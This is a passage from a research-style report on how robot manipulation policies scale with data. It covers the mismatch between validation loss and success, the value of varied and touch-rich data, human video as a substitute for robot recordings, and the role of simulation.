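The most careful trials used a much smaller dataset. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros et al., 2025), from Toyota Research Institute (TRI), compares policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of data covering hundreds of tasks with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The study later appeared in *Science Robotics*.

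The evaluators did not know which policy was running. The policies ran in random order, and an image overlaid on the camera view helped staff return every object to the same starting position. Each policy attempted each real-world task 50 times under each condition, far more than in most robotics papers.

TRI's *Pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning* reports that pretrained policies need three to five times less task data than single-task policies in settings that demand robustness. In simulation, pretrained policies matched single-task ones with less than 30% of the task data. In a task that involved setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy given all of them.

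The pretrained policy still needed task data. Without further training on the task, it did no better overall than a single-task policy and sometimes did worse, though an error in how the team had scaled its data may have contributed. TRI tested the effect of more pretraining data only in simulation, where it helped most when task data was scarce. The team suggests that a policy with plenty of task data may need less pretraining. A team short of task data can therefore make up part of the shortage with general recordings if those are cheaper to collect.

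### Does lower prediction error mean more success?

A company that can predict its model's error still needs to know how that error affects a robot's performance. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that as the robot data used to pretrain a world-action model grew from 250 to 5,000 hours, validation loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, and success on real tasks rose.

That agreement may mean less than it appears to. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares policies' error on held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 trials on a real, low-cost robot arm. The four types of policy were trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. Within each type, lower error generally went with higher success. But the number of demonstrations predicted success equally well, and among policies trained on the same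 demonstrations, error was unrelated to success.

More data lowers error and raises success, so the two will be correlated when an experiment varies the amount of data. That correlation doesn't mean that the policy with lower error is the better of two. When Cowling compared policies of different types, ranking them by error almost exactly reversed their ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

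That policy stayed still in almost all its trials. The demonstrations began with a pause before the operator moved, and the policy seems to have learned not to move. Held-out demonstrations could not reveal the fault because the operator always moved eventually. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. TRI's researchers saw a similar problem in simulation, where one pretrained policy failed to leave its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts to turn over a cup.

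Two other policies in Cowling's study had nearly equal errors but succeeded 38% and 73% of the time. Once the arm had started moving, their success rates were 71% and 73%.

Averaging error over a whole trajectory also gives every moment equal weight, even though some matter more than others. A gripper carrying a bottle can take a high path or a low one without consequence, but a small mistake while grasping it ends the attempt. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent mark the moments that decide a task, such as grasping and insertion, and counted errors only there. They also adjusted for small differences in timing. Over 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

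Five of those policies differed only in how much data they had, which is the comparison scaling studies make. Among these five, the ordinary average error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. With the corrected measure, the correlation was −0.70. These results show that lower average error doesn't guarantee more success, though five policies in one simulator cannot overturn the larger experiments, where policies with lower error did succeed more often. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.08) between the best validation loss and success at inserting an object after picking it up.

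The fitted laws from GEN-0 and Astribot both describe prediction error, so they are good evidence that models learn more from more data but weak evidence about when a robot will be reliable. The success rates from Xiaomi, Robbyant and TRI are more direct evidence of reliability, although they cover fewer hours of data.

### Which curves have flattened?

When the model was large enough, all of these companies' results were still improving at the largest amount of robot or gripper data tested. But the companies were testing their own models, and it would have been awkward to announce that more data had stopped helping, so the published results may look better than the full set.

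The clearest plateau appeared in GEN-0's billion-parameter models, and using a larger model removed it. Xiaomi's runs on 2,500 and 5,000 hours of recordings stopped improving partway through training, but runs on more recordings kept improving.

Tasks that demand high precision may reach a plateau that is harder to remove. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) finds that the failure rate on three manipulation tasks falls as a power law in the number of demonstrations, which came from scripted or trained programs. But the number needed for a given success rate rises ever more steeply as the task's tolerance tightens towards a limit. Near that limit, another tenfold increase in data improves precision very little.

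Training robots on more video of people has had mixed results. *EgoScale* (2026) reports no diminishing returns up to 20,000 hours of video, and in *HumanScale* (2026) error was still falling at 5,000 hours. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) held the robot data fixed and varied the amount of video. Average success with hand-motion labels rose from 58% at 1,000 hours to 75% at 3,000, then fell to 55% at 5,000. With a different kind of action label, the same 5,000 hours gave 85%.

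## Does it matter more what the data contains than how much there is?

At the amounts of data robots have today, what the data contains often matters more than how much there is. Changing only the action labels made a large difference in *LAPT-Scale*, and researchers have found similarly large effects when they change what is in the recordings but keep the number fixed. Robotics may therefore need recordings from more places, recordings that include the reason for each movement, and perhaps recordings of touch. In that case, data would still be the limit, but a million more hours of the usual kind wouldn't remove it.

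### New places or more repetitions

The best-known evidence that variety matters is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by a team at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes. The team used handheld grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water and of placing a computer mouse on its pad. It trained each policy on a single task, varying the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. It ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, always in places or with objects that were not in the training data.

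The gap between actual and perfect scores shrank roughly as a power law as the number of places and objects grew. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair of a place and an object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a later paper on video of skilled work, highlights one comparison from the results. The pouring score rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen, but was 0.73 when each of the sixteen had four objects instead of one.

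The team then tested this approach on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. In one afternoon, four people recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places.

That is very little work for such a result, but each policy could do only one task. The policies also started from DINOv2, a model already trained on a large collection of images. When the team trained an image model of the same size from scratch, the pouring score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03. Near-perfect scores also require far more data, even with good variety. On the mouse task, the policy scored 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. Someone has to visit all those places, and a count of hours doesn't include that work.

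In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how variety in pretraining data affects a policy that learns many tasks. They drew three equal-sized sets from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million trajectories from one type of robot. They pretrained a policy on each set, fine-tuned it on four tasks, including making a sandwich, and gave partial credit for incomplete attempts.

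- Recordings from only a tenth of the scenes gave an average score of 0.33.
- Recordings of only a tenth of the tasks, picked for their relevance to the test, gave 0.36.
- A tenth of the recordings of every task gave 0.46, even though fewer of them showed the skills the test required.

More data helped too. With the same variety, going from 100,000 to a million demonstrations raised the score from 0.47 to 0.58. That gain of 0.11 is slightly smaller than the 0.13 gap between the few-scenes set and the fully varied one, so varying the recordings helped about as much as collecting ten times as many. The fitted exponent for volume is only 0.08, so halving the shortfall with volume alone would take nearly 6,000 times as much data.

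Not all variety in the data is useful. Operators work at different speeds, so when two people make the same movement from the same starting image, the policy is trained on two different correct answers for the next second of motion. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings towards a typical speed for each situation, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, a gain they considered comparable to using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Several of the team worked for AgiBot, which made the robot and the dataset, but the speed result doesn't make the company's recordings look better.

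Later work also suggests that variety has to match what the robot will face. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), engineers improved a policy on eight tasks that differed either in scene or in object. Varying the scene gave 6.6 percentage points more success in new scenes, while varying the object gave 9.4 points more with new objects. Adding variety eventually brings smaller gains, just as adding data does. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) compared 76 policies trained with one to sixteen objects, and curves that level off fitted the results better than a power law.

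### Recording the reason for a movement

Even a varied dataset can leave out what the operator was looking at. Maniformer, the AgiBot subsidiary that sells robot data, tested this in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026). Its engineers placed a block outside the robot's initial camera view and had operators pick it up with whichever robot hand was nearer. They collected demonstrations in three ways and used each set to fine-tune π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They then tested each resulting policy in 30 trials.

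| How operators made the demonstrations | Correct arm | Block picked and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in the room, where they could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| Using the robot's view, but knowing in advance where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Leaning the robot over to find the block, then choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

The policy reliably chose the correct arm only when the block had appeared in the recording before the operator chose an arm. When operators merely had the same view as the robot, the policy chose correctly 53% of the time, no better than chance. A shared view is therefore not enough, although that is roughly how the Chinese press described the experiment's lesson.

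A little arithmetic shows why more demonstrations wouldn't have helped. Call the left arm −1 and the right arm +1, and suppose each is correct half the time. If the block is out of view, the starting image is the same in both cases, so the policy must make the same prediction â for both. Its average squared error is

½(â + 1)² + ½(â − 1)² = â² + 1

The lowest this error can go is 1, at â = 0, which means choosing neither arm. A policy that has to choose one can only guess. The minimum is the same for a hundred demonstrations as for a hundred million, so in the scaling formula it belongs to the floor E, which more data does not reduce.

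Maniformer has a commercial reason to stress data quality, and it tested only one policy model on one simple task. But the arm-choice result is almost a logical necessity, so accepting it takes less trust in the company than most company figures do. It is harder to judge how relevant the result is to other tasks. The robot still failed to pick and place the block in 12 of 30 trials when it chose the right arm every time, so the missing view was only one of its problems.

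The same paper found other faults in data that counting hours would not reveal. When 80 of 100 demonstrations contained pauses and detours, the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance and took 29% longer to finish. Another experiment simulated robots whose joint sensors were calibrated to different zero positions. Success at the precise part of a test-tube task was 27% when no demonstrations matched the test robot's calibration. It rose to 67% when 25 of 100 matched, about the same as the 63% when all 100 matched.

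Buyers of robot data are running into similar problems at a much larger scale. In November 2026, Peng asked Maniformer's chairman, Yao Maoqing, about a rumor that a company had bought a million hours of data and could use only 10 to 20% of it, and Yao said it was true. Yao blamed suppliers who collect "blind", without finding out what robot companies need. Single-camera footage of people folding clothes indoors is so easy to make that the market is flooded with it, and some sellers offer the same recordings again at a lower price.

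If those percentages are right, the buyer got 100,000 to 200,000 useful hours and paid five to ten times the listed price for each. Some of the rest may have been good footage of a kind the buyer already had plenty of. Yao sells the more elaborate recordings, made with several cameras and touch sensors, that customers supposedly want instead. But in Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers also complained about inconsistent quality, and several have started collecting their own data.

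### Does video leave out touch?

Cameras also don't record what a hand feels. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks (2025) argues that most of the video now being collected is therefore the wrong data for teaching robots to use their hands. Brooks led a humanoid-robot group at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold factory robots.

Brooks starts with the successes of machine learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from data that people already knew how to record, store and send in a form others could understand, thanks to decades of work on telephones and cameras and the much longer history of writing. Nobody has developed anything comparable for touch. Yet human hands depend on touch, and each has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks points to a film from a Swedish laboratory in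 which a woman takes a match from its box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes four times as long. Figure and Tesla were training humanoids on video of people, and Brooks calls the hope of teaching dexterity without being able to record touch "probably dumb".

The woman does light the match, which weakens the film as evidence, though she could still feel forces in her muscles and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. Brooks also has a stake in the question. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it isn't building humanoids.

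Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed a better test: fifteen household challenges for humanoids, which Brooks cited as examples of the dexterity that robots lack. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots used a key, washed a greasy pan and spread peanut butter. Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and wiping glass to need force feedback, but the company used only cameras and pincer grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

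Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks took under nine hours of new data and that the average success rate was 52%. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, and that model failed at every task. A few hours of well-matched data were enough to reach the 52% rate only because the main model had already learned from a large amount of robot data. Hardware also limited the robots, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt.

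So Brooks was too pessimistic about what cameras could do, at least for these tasks. But experiments that add or remove touch suggest that it often helps robots work more reliably. In *Dex-X* (2026), a robot hand picked up a cube in 28 of 30 trials using vision and touch, compared with 11 without touch and 14 without vision. In *TacO* (2026), adding touch raised success rates at inserting plugs and reorienting objects from 10–60% to 30–80%, depending on the setup.

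*TacO* also shows a version of the block problem. Heavy and light objects that look alike need different grips, and more video would not have helped because a camera can't show which is which. Policies that used only vision tended to settle on an average gripper width, while those with touch learned one width for light objects and another for heavy ones.

Adding touch sensors doesn't reliably help, though. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested recent policies on six tasks that depend on contact. The vision-only policies did poorly, and adding touch didn't meaningfully improve them. The team suspects that the sensors covered too little of the gripper and that the policies had trouble turning touch signals into suitable movements. If so, recording much more data from the same sensors might not help much either.

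Some of the benefit of touch data may also be available without a huge dataset. *SimpleTouch* (2026) adds touch signals to a vision-language-action model without first training it on large amounts of touch data. The model succeeded 71.3% of the time on four real tasks, compared with 62.5% for a competing model that had such training. A better-placed camera can sometimes provide part of the same benefit. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch helped most on contact-heavy tasks when the robot had no close-up view from its wrist, though the study used one robot and one type of sensor.

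### How far can 23 hours go?

If the contents of the data matter so much, a small, carefully designed dataset should be able to beat a large general one. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) report such a result in *Contact-Anchored Policies*. They used 23.1 hours of handheld-gripper data to train small policies to pick up objects and to open and close doors and drawers. The 20,365 demonstrations came from 424 environments, with an average of about three minutes of recording and 48 demonstrations in each, close to the 50 demonstrations that the Tsinghua team recommended.

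Each policy is given the point in space where the gripper should touch the object, rather than a written instruction. For picking and opening, software finds this point after the recording by detecting when the gripper stops closing, then calculates where the point was relative to the camera in every earlier frame. Labeling the data with what the person was reaching for therefore takes almost no extra work.

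The policies succeeded at 83% of picks, 81% of openings and 96% of closings in places and with objects they had never encountered. Three outside institutions tested picking and found success rates between 72% and 88%. On one type of robot arm, the picking policy succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 25% for a version of π0.5, a far larger general model.

That comparison covered only picking. For opening, the baseline was a hand-built system that locates the handle and plans a path to it, and it succeeded 58% of the time. Closing had no baseline. The picking test was also somewhat uneven, because π0.5 had a different gripper and cameras and received only a written request.

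Much of the advantage seems to come from the contact point. When Cui and colleagues trained on the same data without it, success fell to 14% for picking, 8% for opening and 58% for closing. In tests on another robot, a simple script with no learned policy picked up 62% of objects by moving to the point and closing the gripper. The policy trained on the 23 hours of data did a good deal better than the script, particularly at turning the gripper to suit the object, but it was also given the contact point.

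In the main tests, a person supplied that point. When Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 chose it instead, success hardly changed, so the system is practical without a human helper. But Gemini learned to recognise objects from a vast amount of other data, which is partly why this dataset can be small.

The method is also much less general. π0.5 can attempt many kinds of task from a written request, whereas each of these policies has one skill. A larger model can call them in sequence, which let a robot clear a table in all ten attempts and fetch coffee beans from a cabinet in six of ten. Each new skill still needs its own recordings. The three existing skills took an average of about eight hours each. At that rate, the 87 common skills in AgiBot World might take some 700 hours, less than 1% of GEN-0's 270,000. That estimate assumes the other skills are as simple as opening a drawer, but folding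 a shirt takes two hands and several points of contact, neither of which the method handles yet.

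## Can recordings of people replace recordings of robots?

Recordings of people can already replace most of the robot data in pretraining, but nearly every policy trained on them still needs some robot data before it can do a task. If they could replace all of it, the supply of training data would depend on cameras and willing people instead of fleets of robots. *Egocentric-100K*, a dataset of manual labour, holds 100,405 hours of video from about 14,200 workers, who filmed an average of seven hours each, or roughly one working day. A hundred robots like those in the Beijing data centre, each recording one usable hour per shift, would need nearly three years to match that.

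Other suppliers work similarly. Reka released 10,000 hours of household video from a paid network of more than 100,000 people, some of whom filmed with phones in head mounts. In November 2026, NVIDIA published 100,000 hours of the million-hour Human-1M collection.

Bare hands are easier to film, but models learn more easily from recordings of people using handheld grippers, because the gripper is similar to the robot's own hand. Xiaomi pretrained its model on recordings with handheld grippers, and Generalist AI pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data.

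### From a hand to a robot's joints

*EgoScale*, by researchers at NVIDIA and two American universities, converts video of bare hands into training data for a two-armed robot in four steps. Each of the first three steps loses something.

1. **Track the hands.** Software works out how the head-worn camera moved and locates 21 points on each hand in every frame. It records the wrist's movement relative to where the wrist started, so that a turn of the head doesn't count as a movement of the arm. The estimates are noisy, and they contain no forces.
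2. **Map the motion onto the robot's joints.** A program searches for the angles of the robot hand's 22 joints that best match the tracked points without exceeding the joints' limits. This is where body shape gets in the way, since the robot can't copy every human pose. A two-finger gripper loses far more. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, reduce each hand to the position and angle of the wrist and a single number for how open the gripper should be, calculated from the distance between thumb and index finger.
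3. **Pretrain.** The policy learns to predict these movements from the video and a written instruction. It gets a blank placeholder where a robot recording would have joint readings. It also sees everything from a person's head, usually without the close-up wrist views that many robots rely on.
4. **Align with robot data.** People and a robot perform the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras, which gives about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. Training on both connects what the policy learned from people to the robot's own cameras and joints. It can't restore the forces missing from the original video.

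The result depends heavily on how human motion is mapped to the robot. When *EgoScale* kept only the wrist motion, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Predicting fingertip positions worked better, but inconsistently, because small errors could produce impossible joint angles.

### What 20,000 hours of video adds

The pretraining set came to 20,854 hours and included homes, shops and repair workshops. Most of it had rough hand tracking, but 829 hours came from *EgoDex* (2025), which records the position of every finger joint precisely. The team pretrained copies of the model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, then measured how well each predicted hand movements in unseen video. The error L followed this curve almost perfectly:

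L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the error would then reach zero at about 3,000 hours and turn negative beyond that, which is impossible for a squared error. The constants make sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002.

Each equal reduction in error takes twice as much video as the last. If that trend continued, error would reach zero at about three million hours of video, so the curve must flatten before that point. Figure's users were uploading that much video every four weeks by October 2026.

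Tests on real robots are more informative. The engineers post-trained each copy on five tasks, using 100 teleoperated demonstrations for most of them. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gave credit for partly completed attempts, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000 hours.

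Those models were trained without the alignment step, which matters most when robot demonstrations are scarce. With alignment, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones produced a score of 0.88 at folding a shirt. The score for unscrewing water bottles was 0.55, with the same number of demonstrations for each bottle. Models trained without either the human pretraining or the alignment failed at both tasks. The team concludes that human video makes robot data more effective but does not replace it.

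A later experiment supports the idea that the video itself causes much of the gain. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data, simulated data and number of training steps fixed. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in video.

### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar scenes

Ma's team went further, to 50,000 hours, and released the data and the models. The team started with more than 104,000 hours and discarded over half, mostly because hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nothing was happening.

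The team pretrained world-action models on different amounts of this video, post-trained each on 50 robot demonstrations per task, and tested them on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Human video made a large difference in altered scenes but very little in scenes like those in the demonstrations. In the latter, the success rate was 88% without human video and stayed between 87% and 89% however much the team added.

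| Human video used in pretraining | Success with new backgrounds and table textures | Success with lighting, clutter and table height changed too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 8% |
| 100 hours | 49% | 22% |
| 5,000 hours | 62% | 32% |
| 50,000 hours | 73% | 43% |

The last tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points in both columns. If that rate continued, reaching 90% in the hardest setting would take more than a billion hours of video.

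Much of the same gain may be possible with far less human video. In a side experiment, the engineers pretrained on only 1,000 hours of it but randomly varied the colour and brightness of the robot images during post-training. The success rate was about 84% with new backgrounds and 52–54% in the hardest setting, both higher than with 50,000 hours and unvaried images. The two datasets had different mixes of sources, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the extra video probably helped partly by teaching the model to ignore changes in appearance.

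The final model trained only on human video also had a longer post-training stage. It scored 92% in familiar scenes and 69% in the hardest setting. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark that also tests memory and precision, it succeeded only 14% of the time, and the best competitor the team lists reached only 18%. On the RoboDojo tasks that the team had left out of post-training, the model succeeded just 1.5% of the time, so 50,000 hours of human video had given it very little ability to do a new task without demonstrations.

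Results on a real robot looked much like those in simulation. On four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk, adding human video to the training data raised success from 58% to 88% under familiar conditions. When the tablecloth or the lighting changed, the model trained with human video succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, compared with one of 40 for the model trained without it.

Video helped much more when it came with tracked hand movements. With 1,000 hours of video and no hand movements to predict, the success rate with new backgrounds was 13%. It rose to 35% when half the footage included hand movements. Footage with only text captions may therefore be far less useful than its length suggests, which is a reason for caution about the largest collections.

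### An hour of people against an hour of robots

Ma and colleagues also pretrained some models on human video and others on the same amount of robot recordings. About 60% of the largest robot set came from Allshire's team. At 100 hours, robot data was slightly better in altered scenes. From 500 hours upwards, human video was better in every setting. Models pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video also beat those pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, scoring 48% against 46% with new backgrounds, for example.

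This result is the best evidence that recordings of people can replace recordings of robots in pretraining, although the test somewhat favored the human video. The engineers removed the wrist-camera views from the robot recordings to match the human video, and those views are one advantage of recording a robot. After pretraining, the models still needed 50 robot demonstrations of each task.

Robot data helped more than human video when there were no demonstrations of the task. For this test, Ma and colleagues built a second model that receives a picture of the desired result. They couldn't test a model trained only on human video, because it had never learned how any robot moves. In simulation, increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised the success rate from 2.8% to 11.5%, or about 3 percentage points per doubling. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised it to 13.9%, or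 about 1.2 points per doubling of the combined dataset.

On a real robot, the same addition raised average success across 20 tasks from 20% to 30.5%, and the number of tasks the robot completed at least once rose from 10 to 16. When the team then gave robot and human recordings equal weight in training, success on the ten hard tasks rose from 19% to 27%, which the paper presents as a gain from protecting the robot data. But success on the ten easy tasks fell from 42% to 31%, and the overall average fell to 29%. Each task had only ten trials, so neither the gain on hard tasks nor the loss on easy ones is certain.

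### Half an hour of video and no robot

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate policy for each of four tasks without any robot data, using 30 minutes of video from a person wearing camera glasses. The robot succeeded in 92.5% of trials, with 40 trials per task. A standard policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded in 51%.

The engineers built in much of the correspondence between hands and grippers rather than leaving the model to learn it. Their software erases the person's arm from each frame and draws a virtual gripper in its place. It also tracks every object and gives the model the position of each hand relative to each object. As a result, the model receives similar input whether a hand or a gripper is approaching a croissant.

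Most of the improvement came from the relative positions. On a plant-watering task, a policy given only the raw human video succeeded 7.5% of the time. Using images of a real robot, which removed the visual mismatch, raised the success rate to 32.5%. Adding the relative positions to the raw human video instead raised it to 85%, and the full system reached 95%.

Some of the lead over teleoperation came from the policy's design. On a bread-serving task, Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded 95% of the time when trained with human video and 65% when trained with teleoperation, while the standard policy scored 52.5%. People also work faster with their own hands. A demonstration takes about 40 seconds, against 60 for teleoperation, so half an hour yields 45 demonstrations instead of 30.

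The method works only for two-finger grippers, though, and is accurate only to about a centimetre. It relies on objects not slipping once gripped, and success drops sharply without the glasses' stereo hand tracking. Each policy trained this way does a single task, as do Cui and colleagues' contact-point policies.

### Levine's objection

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, doubts that training on substitutes like these can make robots very capable. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that whether the substitute is human video, handheld grippers or simulation, engineers have to decide how it corresponds to a real robot, and the policy can learn only from what the two have in common.

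Levine expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because a stronger model is better at distinguishing a human hand from a gripper and so is less likely to apply what it learns from one to the other. Engineers can hide the difference, but doing so removes information the model could have used. Levine therefore wants substitute data to supplement robot data, not replace it. One reader replied that tennis players develop most of their skill through drills, and that the useful question is how much experience of the real task a learner needs.

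*HumanEgo* is a good test of the first part of this argument because it relies heavily on correspondences that engineers designed. The method works very well when those correspondences hold, and most of its limits are cases where they don't, such as a slipping object or a hand with more fingers. That supports Levine, although a robot that does a narrow job reliably after half an hour of filming could still be useful.

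The prediction about stronger models has held up less well, and some of the evidence against it comes from Levine's own company. Levine co-wrote *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which added 14 hours of human video to π0.5's training data. The video showed things that were missing from the robot data.

- Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%.
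- Success at tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home rose from 25% to 50%.
- The score for clearing unfamiliar objects from a table rose from 53% to 63%.
- Accuracy at sorting eggs by colour rose from 57%, close to chance, to 78%.

The team repeated the experiment with less varied robot pretraining. Human video didn't help with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety. It clearly helped with three quarters, and helped most when the pretraining also included other types of robot. As the pretraining became more varied, the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings moved closer together. Levine's essay suggests that a more capable model would instead separate them.

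The same study shows why robot data still matters. Kareer and colleagues found it hard to judge from video how far a hand was open, so the policy learned to work its gripper from robot data alone. On the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as useful as new recordings from the target robot. On the table-clearing task, the policy scored 25% with human video and 65% with the robot recordings.

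Without robot pretraining, human video was useless to Kareer's team but brought Ma's team large gains. Ma's team used up to 3,500 times as much video and then taught every task with robot demonstrations. Kareer's team used a few hours of video to teach something that the robot had never been shown. A model probably has to learn how hands relate to grippers before it can learn from so little video.

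By March 2026 Levine was emphasising varied training data. According to a summary of Invest Like the Best's *Building LLMs for the Physical World* (2026), he argued that a model trained this way develops a physical understanding that carries over to new tasks with little extra data. That argument is compatible both with treating people as one more kind of body to learn from, as Kareer's team did, and with the essay's view that human video should be a supplement.

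On the evidence so far, Levine is right that a general-purpose robot needs some robot data, but the amount can be small. *EgoScale* used four hours of robot data for alignment and then, for most tasks, 100 demonstrations. Robots need much more data to do new tasks without demonstrations. Even 14,618 hours of robot data and three times as much human video gave a success rate of only about 30%. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine hopes that robots will improve from their own experience once they are at work.

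## Can simulation and generated video turn computing power into data?

Computing power can supply nearly all the data for walking, since robots now learn to walk almost entirely in simulation. For handling objects, it can make a small amount of real data go much further, but so far it hasn't removed the need for that data.

A computer running 4,000 virtual robots at the speed of real ones would produce 4,000 hours of experience every hour, with exact action labels. That is more than the 3,553 hours that Allshire's team recorded with real arms. If simulated experience taught a robot as much as real experience does, developers could overcome the data shortage by buying more computing power.

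Results in other fields give some reason to hope that simulation can help. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has made AI very good at tasks such as competitive programming, where a simulator or another fast check can score each attempt. It has achieved much less with household robots, whose attempts are slow and expensive.

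### Learning to walk in virtual worlds

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy trained in a single simulated world comes to depend on that world's errors. It then performs worse on a real robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. To reduce this gap, engineers use domain randomisation, which means training the policy in thousands of simulated worlds with randomly varied friction, weights and terrain. A policy that copes with all of them should also cope with the real world, because the real world should resemble one more variation.

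Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common version for legged robots:

1. The program runs many copies of the robot, each with different terrain, friction and disturbances.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a "teacher" policy, which receives facts that only a simulation can supply, such as the exact friction under a foot.
3. A "student" policy learns to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot can sense: the recent angles of its joints and the readings of its motion sensor. If a foot has just slid further than usual, those readings reflect it, and the student can learn to step as the teacher would on slippery ground.
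4. Engineers copy the student onto the real robot.

According to the newsletter *The Year of RL in Robotics*, the sim-to-real gap is no longer a major obstacle to walking, although even related skills such as running and dancing still needed separate models. Some real data contributed to this success. Fey, Margolis and colleagues used recordings from a real robot to model its motors before training it in simulation for athletic tasks such as throwing a ball as far as possible.

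### Why hands are harder than legs

According to *The Simulation Stack in Robotics*, a survey by the investment firm Wing VC, physics simulators are good at modeling rigid bodies, hard contact and the robot's own motion, but poor at modeling cloth, cables, liquids, suction grippers and touch. Most handling tasks involve at least one of the things they model poorly.

Even a rigid mug is harder to simulate than it looks. A gripper squeezing it from both sides holds it only if

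2μF ≥ mg

where F is the force from each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction and mg is the mug's weight. A half-kilogram mug weighs about 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons, but if the mug is wet and μ is 0.25, each needs 9.8. A policy trained with the wrong value drops the mug. Randomising the friction prevents that, but it may teach the policy to grip everything hard enough for the wettest mug, which is a bad way to pick up a peach. A robot that could feel slipping could adjust its grip, except that touch is one of the things simulators model badly.

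A simulator for a walking robot mostly has to model the robot itself accurately, and the robot stays the same from day to day, though friction matters too. A simulator for a gripper also has to model each new object the gripper handles. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* notes that engineers often have to specify each object's shape, friction and softness by hand, and that a large gap between simulation and reality may still remain. Someone collecting real data can use whatever objects are at hand without modeling them.

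Scoring the attempts is also harder. *The Year of RL in Robotics* summarizes the reward for walking as "don't fall" but gives no equally short summary for opening a door.

The best recent results come from carefully rebuilding particular tasks in simulation. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real* (2026) describes a system that captures a real robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations, and reconstructs them in simulation. Its engineers check the copy by running the same movements in simulation and on the real robot, then vary the lighting, clutter, physics and positions to produce thousands of versions.

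Policies trained only in these simulations ran on real robots for an hour without human help. One routed a power cord around a refrigerator, another plugged and unplugged cables, and others moved test tubes or picked single pencils out of a pile. This is progress, because Wing VC lists cables among the things that physics programs model badly. But World Labs, which sells the technology, doesn't report success rates for these tasks or how many hour-long runs it attempted.

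### Turning internet video into robot data

A video model is another kind of simulator. It learns from internet footage how cloth crumples and water pours, so nobody has to write equations for them. But it outputs only video, and "pixels don't control a robot", as Vincent Sitzmann of MIT says in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, a project led by NVIDIA, get from pixels to movements in four steps:

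1. They fine-tune a video model on teleoperated recordings of the robot, so that it learns how this robot looks and moves.
2. They give the model a photograph of a starting scene and a written instruction, and it generates a video of the robot carrying out the task.
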